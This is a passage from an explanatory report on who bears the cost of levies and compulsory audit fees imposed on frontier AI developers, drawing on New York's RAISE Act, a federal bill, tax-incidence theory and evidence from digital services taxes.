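# Who bears the cost of levies on frontier AI developers, and how the levies affect entry and location

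## What levies do frontier AI developers face?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to disclose how they handle serious risks, and the officials who review the disclosures need funding. An evaluation levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers that funds testing or oversight of their models. New York has enacted one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a bill in Congress would create a much narrower one. There are also drafts and voluntary schemes, and developers are increasingly required to hire their own inspectors.

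### From chips to users

Several companies usually stand between the factory that makes a chip and the person who types a question into a chatbot. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, sell the processors. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft install them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to build models. Business customers buy access to a model and put it inside a product for end users, such as a tool that lawyers use to search case law. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells to consumers. Cloud providers also often resell other developers' models, so a business can use a model without dealing with the company that made it.

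Developers need computing power ("compute") to train models and to run them. During training, software adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does its tasks well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. US law usually defines a frontier developer as a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Developers pay most of a model's training costs before its first sale, while inference costs rise with every request. Developers measure use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and commonly charge business customers per million tokens.

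Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. The developer may earn nothing from this use and cannot reliably count it.

### Paying a levy and bearing it

If a city charges barbers $2 per haircut to pay for hygiene inspections, the statutory incidence of the charge falls on the barbers, because they are legally obliged to pay it. If a barber then raises the price of a haircut from $30 to $31.20, customers lose $1.20 per haircut and the barber loses 80 cents. If the barber later negotiates a lower rent, the landlord bears some of that 80 cents. The economic incidence is the final division of the loss, after prices, wages and investment have adjusted.

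New York's act places the statutory incidence of its levy, meaning the legal duty to pay it, on frontier developers. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under the act. A cloud provider that resells another firm's model therefore owes no levy for doing so, though it or its customers may still bear some of the cost.

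### New York's assessment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act directs the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the operating expenses of administering the act, including indirect costs (section 1428(4), in the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*). A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

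New York's levy is a pro rata assessment, meaning that officials divide a total cost among the liable firms. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share. The specific penalty for late payment is mild compared with that ban. The office can levy an amount equal to the assessment owed, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as recovery of unpaid assessments. The penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

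The money pays for an office inside the department called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director, on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT will register developers, receive reports of critical safety incidents, collect quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and publish an annual report from 2028. The act doesn't require it to test models. New York also has a new research center to examine whether AI systems are safe and secure (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026), and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts its backing at $55 million. But the assessment covers the cost of administering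 the act's obligations, which on a plain reading excludes a research center, so for now the levy funds only oversight.

Only large developers pay the levy, but DIGIT also oversees smaller ones. Every frontier developer the act covers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whatever its revenue, and members of the public can file reports too. Because the large developers pay for the staff who read all these reports, they in effect subsidize the supervision of their smaller rivals, though the subsidy is probably tiny because so few companies train models at this scale.

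The act doesn't establish how much a developer will owe, because it contains no budget and doesn't specify what the pro rata shares are proportional to. DIGIT can issue rules that would settle this. Its registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and a week later EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) mentioned the assessments but gave no amount or formula.

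The missing measure for setting shares could greatly change what a small developer owes. In an invented example, the office costs $10 million a year and five developers register, with combined revenue of $100 billion, of which the smallest earns $1 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.2 percent of the smallest firm's revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, that firm would owe a twentieth as much, $100,000, or 0.01 percent of its revenue. The definition of revenue also matters. The act counts affiliates' revenue in deciding which developers are large. If the department used the same figure to set the shares, Google's advertising sales would count toward its portion, and a company that sells only AI would owe comparatively little.

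The department already recovers supervision costs from the virtual-currency firms it licenses, under a regulation called Part 102, which it could use as a model for AI developers. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026) notes that the department publishes charts showing how it calculates those assessments for each fiscal year, and that it can bill a firm separately when a particular examination or investigation caused the expense. Under a similar rule for AI, the department could charge a developer for the inquiry into its own incident. However, the RAISE Act mentions only pro rata shares, so the department might struggle to justify separate bills.

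Enforcement by the attorney general and federal law could also affect the size of the assessment. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit on November 17 to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Davis Wright Tremaine read the assessment as covering the DIGIT office's expenses, but the clause refers to the cost of administering the act, and it's unclear whether that includes enforcement by another agency. Federal law could remove the obligations whose administration the assessment funds.

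### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also sort developers into "large" and "very large" tiers by revenue and AI spending. Under section 4(k)(4), the Under Secretary would collect fees from large frontier developers "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection."

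The fee could pay only for registration under subsection (k), which consists of a yearly statement of the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, and a public list of those who have filed. The Under Secretary would also have to write rules for safety plans, license outside verifiers and review incident reports, but the fee would not fund that work. The bill authorizes no appropriations for it either, so it would go undone unless Congress found the money elsewhere. Although the fee should be small, the penalty for late payment is $10,000 a day, much harsher than under New York's law.

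Other sections would impose the larger compulsory costs. Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its published safety plan. Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed firm, to assess continuously whether the plan and the precautions are adequate. Since the tiers are cumulative, a very large developer would pay for registration, the compliance audit and the verifier.

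Nobody knows what the verifier would cost, because the market doesn't exist yet. The bill pushes the cost up by requiring a verifier to report at least every six months, letting it decide whether to report more often, and allowing the Under Secretary to order extra assessments at any time. The developer chooses the verifier, which pushes the cost down but raises the concern that developers will choose a lenient one. Licensed verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, so their fees should include little for liability insurance. The bill also requires the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report annually on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand. Fees could be high if only two or three firms obtain licenses and the largest developers are legally required to hire one.

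An earlier discussion draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026, would have given the federal office far more money. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems, would license verifiers, and large developers would have to hire them for audits twice a year. The draft authorized $100 million a year in appropriations for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and gave the center wider authority to charge fees. Congress would still have had to vote the funds, but the design put much of the cost of federal oversight on taxpayers. The July bill dropped the appropriation and limited the fee authority to registration but kept the duty to hire verifiers, which shifted the scheme's funding from public budgets toward private contracts.

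According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. It is debatable how far a ban on "new" obligations would affect existing laws. If it did displace the RAISE Act's duties, New York would have little left to administer and so little to charge developers for.

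### Pooled funds and hired inspectors

New York's assessment and the federal registration fee both pay for a government office. Developers could instead contribute to a pooled fund, whose managers choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading company contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

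Koivula and Tlaie propose paying evaluators through a fund because of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. An evaluator that depends on contracts with one AI company has a similar incentive to be agreeable. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by prohibiting a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and by prohibiting payment that depends on the result. But the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would remove that choice, which seems to me the stronger protection.

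Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the laboratories would fund. It would resemble a pooled fund if it commissioned tests, and an oversight office if it mainly wrote rules. The contributions would count as an evaluation levy only if the law required them.

Two of these arrangements are law, both at state level. New York charges an assessment, and Illinois SB 315 requires developers to hire third-party auditors. Chip Dispatch lists the Illinois requirement as starting in 2027, and DLA Piper says SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require such audits. The auditor's fee is not strictly a levy, since no public body or common fund collects it, but the law still imposes the cost, and the developer will try to recover it from customers or suppliers as it would a levy. The federal registration fee and the federal verifiers exist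 only in a bill, and no US statute creates a pooled fund.

### What a levy could be charged on

The levy base is the quantity on which officials calculate a levy. A lump-sum levy is the same however much the firm sells.

| Levy base | How the charge works | What raises a firm's bill | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | A fixed amount per firm | A bigger budget or fewer payers | New York, if the shares are equal |
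| Revenue | A percentage of sales, or a share of a fixed total in proportion to sales | Higher sales | New York, if the shares follow revenue |
| Tokens | An amount per million tokens sold | Heavier use of the models | None in the New York law or the federal bills |
| Training compute | An amount per training operation | Larger or more frequent training runs | None; US laws use compute to decide who is covered |
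| AI capital spending | A percentage of investment | New chips and data centers | Koivula and Tlaie's fund |

Each levy base poses different problems. Accountants already check revenue, but a company that builds a model into its search engine or office software can't easily tell how much the model earned. Developers already count tokens for billing, but their systems split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a small, cheap model would be charged the same as one from the most powerful model. (General AI taxes, meant to raise revenue or replace payroll taxes, face the same difficulties.) Developers must already estimate training compute to know whether the law covers them, and New York's definition includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But a levy on training compute would be due before the model had earned anything.

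A levy set as a percentage of capital spending would largely miss a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud provider, because most of its outlay is rent and it buys few chips and builds few data centers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem in its definition of AI-related development expenditures, which it uses to sort developers into tiers. The definition covers money spent on developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company's accounts treat it as investment or as a running cost.

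## What decides who bears a levy?

A levy changes a developer's prices only if it changes the profit from selling one more unit. The pass-through rate is the amount the buyer's price rises for each dollar a levy adds to the seller's cost per unit. The barbers who raised the price of a haircut by $1.20 in response to a $2 charge had a pass-through rate of 0.6. The rate depends on how easily buyers and sellers can do without the trade, and on how much power sellers have over the price. The levy base also matters, because some levies add nothing to the cost of a unit.

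### A market with many sellers

The simplest case is perfect competition, with so many sellers that none can influence the price. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent (economists usually write it as a negative number, but here it is positive). The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent.

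Suppose computing time sells for $10 an hour, the demand elasticity is 1, the supply elasticity is 3, and sellers must pay a new levy of $1 an hour. The price rises by 75 cents, so buyers pay 7.5 percent more and buy 7.5 percent less. Sellers keep $9.75 after the levy, which is 2.5 percent less than before, so they offer 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 percent less. The price settles at $10.75 because the two reductions match. With a smaller rise, buyers would want more hours than sellers offered, and the shortage would push the price up.

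The general formula comes from the same matching. If the levy is t percent of the price and the buyer's price rises by x percent, purchases fall by the demand elasticity times x, and the amount on offer falls by the supply elasticity times (t − x). Setting the two equal gives

pass-through rate = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

which in the example is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. For a small levy, buyers bear that share of the burden and sellers bear the rest. If sellers can expand at constant cost, the supply elasticity is infinite and buyers bear everything. If every chip is already busy and nobody can install more for a year, supply is fixed, the price stays wherever it has to be to ration the chips, and sellers bear everything until new capacity arrives.

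The formula does not depend on who sends the money to the government. If the law made buyers pay the $1, the price before the levy would fall to $9.75 and buyers would still pay $10.75 in total. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin made this point in the 1870s for competitive markets, and Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended it to markets where sellers have power over prices. Moving the legal duty from the seller of a token to its buyer therefore leaves the burden where it was. To move the burden, lawmakers would have to charge a different activity or a different set of competitors. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that lawmakers consider who ought to bear the economic burden when choosing whether to tax developers, deployers or data center owners.

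### Sellers with market power

Few companies sell frontier models, so the formula for competitive markets is only a starting point. A hypothetical developer with no competitors spends $4 per million tokens to run its model. This is its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. At a price of p dollars per million tokens, customers buy 20 − p trillion tokens a year. This demand is linear, meaning that each $1 price increase reduces sales by the same amount. The developer's annual profit before training costs is (p − 4) × (20 − p) million dollars, which is highest at p = 12, halfway between 4 and 20. It charges $12, sells 8 trillion tokens and earns $64 million.

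A levy of $2 per million tokens raises the marginal cost to $6. The most profitable price is now $13, halfway between $6 and $20. The price rises by $1, so the pass-through rate is 1/2. Charging more would lose the developer customers on whom it still earns a wide margin.

The developer loses twice as much from the levy as its users do. The levy collects $14 million. The developer's profit falls by $15 million, to $49 million, and users lose another $7.5 million through higher bills and the uses they give up. Weyl and Fabinger explain why. A monopolist has already chosen its most profitable price, so a small change in that price barely affects its profit. It therefore loses about the full amount of a small levy, and the users' loss is additional. Under monopoly, then, the pass-through rate is the users' loss for each dollar the seller loses.

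With several developers, the standard model is Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. The customers and the $4 cost are the same as before. Each extra trillion tokens sold lowers the price by $1 per million, and the firm loses that dollar on everything it already sells. It therefore stops expanding when its margin, p − 4, equals its own sales in trillions. Across n identical firms, these margins add up to total sales, so n × (p − 4) = 20 − p, which gives p = (20 + 4n) ÷ (n + 1). If every firm's cost rises, the price rises by n/(n + 1) of the increase. One firm passes on half, three firms pass on three quarters, and a very large number pass on nearly everything.

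For three firms, the $2 levy raises the price from $8 to $9.50. Users lose about $16.9 million and the developers together lose $11.3 million, while the levy collects $21 million. Competition has moved most of the burden to users, because competing developers had thinner margins to pay it from. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) note in their survey, *Tax Incidence*, that if identical firms compete on price instead of quantity, they have no margin and the whole levy goes into the price.

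These results depend on linear demand. Suppose instead that the demand elasticity is 2 at every price. A monopolist then maximizes its profit by charging twice its marginal cost, so a $2 levy that raises its marginal cost from $4 to $6 raises its price from $8 to $12, a pass-through rate of 2. For any constant elasticity e above 1, the profit-maximizing price is e/(e − 1) times marginal cost, and the pass-through rate is the same ratio, which is always above 1. The levy still reduces the monopolist's profit, by a third in this example, because it sells less than half as much as before.

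So the same company, with the same costs, might pass on half of a levy or twice the levy, depending on how the remaining customers respond as the price rises. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be high when a product's value varies enormously between customers, and low when it saves everyone a similar sum. A model that mostly saved office workers an hour a day would therefore probably have lower pass-through than one that was extremely valuable to a few drug companies. This is a guess, and there is little evidence to check it against even in older industries. Few studies have estimated the curvature of demand, according to *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by the consultancy RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading.

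The rule that more competitors mean more pass-through also assumes that marginal cost is constant. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, finds that if marginal costs rise even modestly with output, more intense competition lowers pass-through in the normal case where the rate is below 1. A developer's marginal costs rise when it has to rent increasingly expensive chips to serve more customers, so the rule is least reliable when computing power is scarce.

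### Why the levy base matters

The levies discussed so far are charged per token and add directly to marginal cost. A levy that takes a fraction t of revenue instead leaves the developer with (1 − t)p − c per unit, where p is the price and c is marginal cost. This equals (1 − t) × (p − c/(1 − t)). The factor (1 − t) reduces profit at every price by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. The developer therefore sets the same price as an untaxed firm with marginal cost c/(1 − t).

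A revenue levy barely changes prices when margins are high, because most of the money comes out of the margin. For the monopolist with linear demand, a 10 percent levy affects the price as if the cost of running the model had risen from $4 to $4.44 per million tokens. The monopolist passes on half of that increase, so the price rises by 22 cents, while the levy collects $1.22 per million tokens. If running the model cost 40 cents per million tokens, the same levy would raise the effective cost by 4 cents and the price by 2. With a marginal cost of zero, the price wouldn't change.

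Constant-elasticity demand is an important exception. The monopolist then charges a fixed multiple of its cost, so a 10 percent revenue levy raises both cost and price by 11 percent, however wide the margin. Fullerton and Metcalf show that the seller keeps the same price after paying the levy as it received before, so buyers pay the whole levy. A per-token levy that collected the same amount per token would still raise the price more. With an elasticity of 2 and a cost of $4, the price rises by 89 cents under the revenue levy and by $1.78 under the per-token levy.

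A lump-sum levy does not change a firm's most profitable price. If the monopolist owes $9.5 million however much it sells, its best price is still $12, because the levy reduces its profit by the same amount at every price. Gravelle (1998), in *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, an analysis for Congress, applied this reasoning to cigarette makers and concluded that a lump sum for each firm would ordinarily fall on shareholders. RBB Economics acknowledges that firms sometimes pass on fixed costs, and recommends checking their internal documents. But if a developer could raise its profit by charging more after a lump-sum levy, it could have done so before the levy.

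The table compares levies that each collect $9.5 million a year from the monopolist with linear demand.

| Levy base | Charge | Price per million tokens | Developer's loss | Users' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1.29 per million | $12.65 | $9.9 million | $5.0 million |
| Revenue | 10 percent | $12.22 | $9.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Lump sum | $9.5 million | $12.00 | $9.5 million | None |

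The developer loses almost the same amount in every row. The choice of base mostly affects how much users lose as well, so a regulator that wants to raise a given sum from a powerful seller has good reason not to charge by the token.

The name of a levy can be misleading. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose "token taxes", defined as a surcharge on use, to offset the economic harm of automation. But the tax is a percentage of the bill, so at a rate of 10 percent, the tax on a token priced at $1 is 10 cents. It therefore affects prices in the same way as a revenue levy. They would also exempt sales between businesses, and they say pass-through still needs to be modeled.

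Once a model has been trained, a levy on its training compute works like a lump sum, because the developer has already paid it and can't change the amount by changing its prices. Before training, the developer can still avoid the levy. If it expects a $1 billion training run to earn $1.005 billion, it would go ahead without a levy, but a 1 percent levy would add $10 million and lead it to cancel the run or perhaps train a smaller model. Users would then get a weaker or later product, even though the prices of the models they already use wouldn't change. A levy on capital spending, like the contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund, falls in between. It doesn't affect the cost of running chips already in place, but it raises the cost of serving more customers once that requires new chips.

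A lump-sum levy can also fall on users if it causes developers to exit, even if it doesn't change prices at first. In the three-firm example, each developer earns $16 million a year from sales before any levy. Suppose each spends exactly $16 million a year on training. A lump-sum levy of $1 million on each would make all three lose money, though they would keep charging $8 for their existing models. If one then decides not to train a successor, the other two charge $9.33, and users lose about $15 million a year, while the levy collects $2 million. The example is set up so that a small levy can cause exit, and real developers are rarely that close to leaving.

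Exit also affects who bears levies on the other bases. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, Fullerton and Metcalf's formula for a market with free entry gives a pass-through rate of 1 for a per-token levy, compared with three quarters if the number of firms stays at three. Developers leave until those that remain can cover their training costs again, which requires the same margin as before the levy. Exit can also shift more of a revenue levy onto customers. In a model Fullerton and Metcalf review, where products differ and each customer buys the closest match, the number of firms is proportional to the square root of (1 − t), so a 10 percent levy eventually removes about 5 percent of them. Their exit halves the fall in the price that sellers receive after the levy.

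### Sharing out a fixed bill

If New York divides its assessment equally, each large developer owes a lump sum and has no reason to change its prices. If it divides the bill by revenue, the assessment works like a revenue levy, except that the total is fixed, so the rate falls for everyone when one firm sells more.

Let the total be L, the combined revenue of the liable firms R, and one firm's revenue r, so that its share is s = r/R. It owes L × r/R. An extra dollar of sales costs the firm L/R at the going rate. But the dollar also enlarges R, which lowers the rate on all the revenue the firm already had and saves it (L/R) × s. If rivals' revenue doesn't change, the firm pays

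(L/R) × (1 − s)

on the extra dollar. With L of $100 million and R of $100 billion, every firm pays 0.1 percent of its revenue on average. On an additional dollar, though, a firm with a 40 percent share pays 0.06 percent and a firm with a 2 percent share pays 0.098 percent. The largest firm owes $40 million and the small one $2 million, yet the small firm has the stronger reason to pass the charge on. A sole liable firm would pay nothing on an extra dollar, since it would owe the whole of L anyway.

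If the extra dollar comes out of a rival's sales, R doesn't grow, so the firm gets no discount and pays the full 0.1 percent. Either way, the effect on prices is tiny. A rate of 0.06 percent raises marginal cost from $4 to about $4.0024 per million tokens.

The closest precedent comes from tobacco. In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) studied the 1997 agreement between cigarette companies and most state attorneys general, along with the Senate bill that followed. They estimated that the agreement's tax increases would bring governments about $13 billion a year but cost the companies only about $1 billion in profits, because all the companies would raise their prices together. The Senate bill used what they call fixed-revenue taxes, which set the total revenue in advance. They concluded that these would lead to lower prices than ordinary per-pack taxes and cost the companies more.

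Gravelle examined a fixed industry payment split among firms by market share, called it a hybrid of a lump sum and a tax, and expected firms to pass most of it on. In Cournot competition, the price depends on the simple average of the firms' marginal costs. When a fixed bill is split by units sold, it adds the average levy per unit times (1 − s) to a firm's marginal cost, where s is the firm's market share. The average of (1 − s) over n firms is always (n − 1)/n, so the price increase is (n − 1)/n of what a per-unit levy at the same average rate would cause. With five firms, that is 80 percent. If New York ends up with only two or three large developers on its list, the assessment will be closer to a lump sum.

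### When only some competitors pay

A developer that owes a levy may compete with others that don't, perhaps because they are too small or have no legal connection to the state. Suppose only one of the three identical developers, each with costs of $4, has to pay $2 per million tokens. The price depends on the average cost, so it rises by a third as much as before, from $8 to $8.50. RBB Economics gives the general rule that, in Cournot competition, the pass-through rate for a cost that hits one firm is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. Here that is 3/4 ÷ 3, or 1/4. In perfect competition the rate is zero, so a firm that alone owes a levy has to absorb it or leave.

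The liable developer pays $5 million in levy but loses $9.75 million in profit, because it also loses customers. Each exempt rival gains $4.25 million. Users lose about $5.9 million, part of which goes to companies that pay no levy. A liable firm may therefore be right to complain that a levy costs it more than the amount on the bill. The rivals' gains are a cost of the levy that does not appear in the government's accounts.

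AI models differ, so customers who prefer one may accept a higher price before switching. In an illustration by RBB Economics, two firms sell different products and one firm's costs rise by £1. That firm raises its price by 70 pence, and its rival raises its own price by less because it now faces weaker competition. If both firms' costs rose by £1, both would raise their prices by more than 70 pence. A levy on one developer can therefore raise the price that users pay for an exempt developer's model.

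The economic cost of a levy also depends on which firms are exempt. In Weyl and Fabinger's general model, a tax destroys more profit across the industry when it mainly causes firms with strong market power to cut back, and under Cournot competition a firm's market share measures that power. The largest firms have the widest margins, so when sales shift to smaller rivals, the industry earns less on each of those sales. By contrast, a tax on a low-quality imitator can leave firms and customers better off overall if the imitator mostly takes customers from a better product. Evaluation levies with a revenue threshold, like New York's, charge the large firms. There are good reasons to do that, including the greater risk their models may pose, but in this model it doesn't minimize the economic cost per dollar raised.

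These effects are much weaker when the levy isn't charged per token. A lump-sum levy on one developer gives it no reason to raise its price, so its rivals gain no customers in the short run. But the levy does leave that developer with less money to spend on its next model, a loss its rivals don't face.

### Resale through a cloud provider

When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, both companies set a price, and the share of the levy that reaches the customer is the product of their pass-through rates. If the developer passes on half of a levy and the cloud provider passes on half of the resulting price increase, a quarter of the levy reaches the customer.

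Jenkin's point also holds when the developer sells through another firm. In the running example, suppose the monopolist sells only through one cloud provider, which adds its own markup and has no other costs. The developer charges the provider $12 per million tokens, and the provider charges customers $16. A $2 levy on the developer raises these prices to $13 and $16.50. If the law charged the cloud provider instead, the developer would cut its price to $11, the provider would pay $13 including the levy, and customers would still pay $16.50.

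Multiplying pass-through rates across stages can also amplify a levy. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the developer and the cloud provider each charge twice their cost, so a $2 levy adds $8 to the final price. If several cloud providers compete so hard that they resell at cost, the second stage has a pass-through rate of 1, and the final price rises by $4, the same as if customers had bought directly from the developer.

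The contract between the developer and the cloud provider can matter as much as the number of competitors. If the two merge, or agree on a fixed fee plus a price per token equal to the developer's marginal cost, they remove one of the two markups. The levy then passes through the first stage in full, and only the provider's pricing decision affects how much of it reaches customers. With linear demand, a merger would raise the share of the levy passed on to customers from a quarter to half. Their price would still fall from $16.50 to $13, because it would include one markup instead of two.

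Under another possible contract, the developer sets the retail price and the cloud provider keeps a percentage of each sale. This commission affects the developer like a revenue levy. If the provider keeps 20 percent, the developer receives only 80 cents of each dollar, so it needs $2.50 of extra revenue to cover a $2 levy. The monopolist with linear demand would then raise its price by $1.25, compared with $1 if it sold directly, and the provider would keep 20 percent of the increase.

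## What happened to prices when other industries were charged?

In theory, the pass-through rate of a levy can range from zero to well above 1, depending on demand, competition and the levy base. Evidence from older charges narrows this range a little. Governments have imposed levies on large technology firms, banks, telephone companies, stockbrokers and drug makers, sometimes to fund the agencies that regulate them, and economists have estimated what happened to prices in several of these cases.

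A surcharge on a bill doesn't show who bears a levy. If a company had planned to raise its prices by 3 percent and adds a 3 percent "tax surcharge" instead, its customers pay what they would have paid without the levy. To measure pass-through, economists have to estimate the price the company would otherwise have charged. They often use difference-in-differences, which compares the price change at firms that owe the levy with the change over the same period at similar firms that don't, and attributes the gap to the levy. This works only if the two groups' prices would have moved in parallel without the levy.

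### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue that large technology firms earn from users in a particular country. The rate is 3 percent in France, Italy and Spain and 2 percent in Britain, according to *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025). The taxes apply only to groups whose worldwide revenue exceeds €750 million, or £500 million in Britain, and whose revenue inside the country exceeds a much smaller threshold. All four countries tax the fees that online marketplaces charge merchants. France, Italy and Spain also tax online advertising, and Britain taxes search engines and social media. Very few firms are liable, and in Britain five of them paid about 90 percent of the total.

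Several companies announced that they would pass digital services taxes on to their customers. Amazon raised its fees for French merchants when France adopted its tax in 2019, and announced a 2 percent increase for British merchants a year later, according to Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax*. IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax* reports that the British increase applied to both Amazon's sales commission and its charges for storing and delivering goods. Google added a surcharge to advertising in Britain and a 5 percent surcharge in Austria, and told IT Pro that customers typically bear such costs. Apple left App Store prices unchanged in Britain, France and Italy but reduced what it pays app developers. eBay declined to pass on the British tax.

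Before the French tax took effect, an economic impact assessment cited by Tax Foundation predicted that consumers would bear 55 percent of the burden, online merchants 40 percent and the digital companies 5 percent. But EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* makes a good argument that these companies may earn extra revenue at little marginal cost, in which case they could bear the tax themselves. The previous section made the same argument, that a revenue levy mostly comes out of profit margins when they are wide.

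Langenmayr and Muddasani tested these predictions on Amazon. The taxes cover the fees Amazon charges other merchants to sell through its site, but not Amazon's own sales. They first studied what merchants pay Amazon to store, pack and ship their goods. They collected 14 price lists from December 2017 to February 2022, with 180 combinations of product type, packaging, size and weight for each country. They compared the taxed countries with Germany, which had no such tax, and with countries that had not yet begun collecting one.

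They then checked whether merchants raised their own prices. They compared the prices of identical products on the same Amazon site, some sold by merchants who used Amazon's warehouses and some by Amazon itself, from a year before each tax began to a year after.

| Country | Tax rate | Rise in Amazon's storage and shipping fees | Rise in merchants' prices | Price rise per €1 or £1 of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
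| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not statistically significant | 0.8% | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Britain | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.3 to 2.7 |

The 2025 version of the paper reported that Amazon raised its fees by about half of the tax on average, or by nearly all of it if every fee category counted equally. The 2026 version (Langenmayr and Muddasani) concludes that fees rose by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries. Both versions conclude that merchants passed most of the increase on to shoppers.

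The estimates for single countries are imprecise. The French estimate ranges from 0.3 to 4.7 percent, so Amazon might have passed on anywhere from a tenth of the tax to one and a half times the tax. The British estimate is higher than the 2 percent increase Amazon announced, since even the low end of its range is about 2.5 percent. Other costs probably raised Amazon's British fees at the same time, which is a reason to doubt that the tax explains all of the increase in other countries.

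The estimated price increases are also larger than the tax can easily explain. On a typical French product, the tax came to about 23 cents, while the price rose by 25 to 53 cents. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that merchants rounded prices up to figures such as €19.99, or that Amazon also raised fees the researchers couldn't observe, most importantly the commission on each sale, which they assumed was 15 percent throughout. Their comparison also assumes that Amazon's own prices stayed the same. If Amazon raised them as its competitors became more expensive, the true effect on shoppers was even larger, although a comparison of Amazon's prices across countries showed no sign of this.

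A comparison of book prices makes the results more credible. Laws in France and Spain let publishers fix the retail price of new books, so merchants there had little freedom to pass on the tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no increase in book prices in those two countries. In Britain, where merchants set their own book prices, those prices rose about as much as the prices of other products.

Other research on Amazon suggests that merchants bear more of the cost. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two fee increases that affected only some products and found that about 45 percent of an increase in seller fees reached consumers. If Amazon passes the whole tax on to merchants and Tsai's figure holds, shoppers bear a little under half of it and merchants the rest. The two studies differ on how merchants and shoppers divide the burden, but neither gives much reason to think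 that Amazon bears most of it.

This doesn't refute the argument about low marginal costs, because Amazon spends a lot on the workers, vans and warehouse space needed to store and ship each extra parcel. Google spends very little to show one more advertisement, so its surcharge would be a better test. The Amazon study doesn't cover advertising, but it cites work on Facebook by Lassmann and colleagues, who found that corporate taxes were passed through to advertising prices.

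### Bank levies

After the 2008 financial crisis, many European governments began charging banks a small percentage of their assets or debts each year. Hungary's levy, introduced in 2010, was the largest relative to the economy. Each year it took 0.53 percent of assets, not counting loans between banks, from banks with more than €185 million in assets and 0.15 percent from smaller ones.

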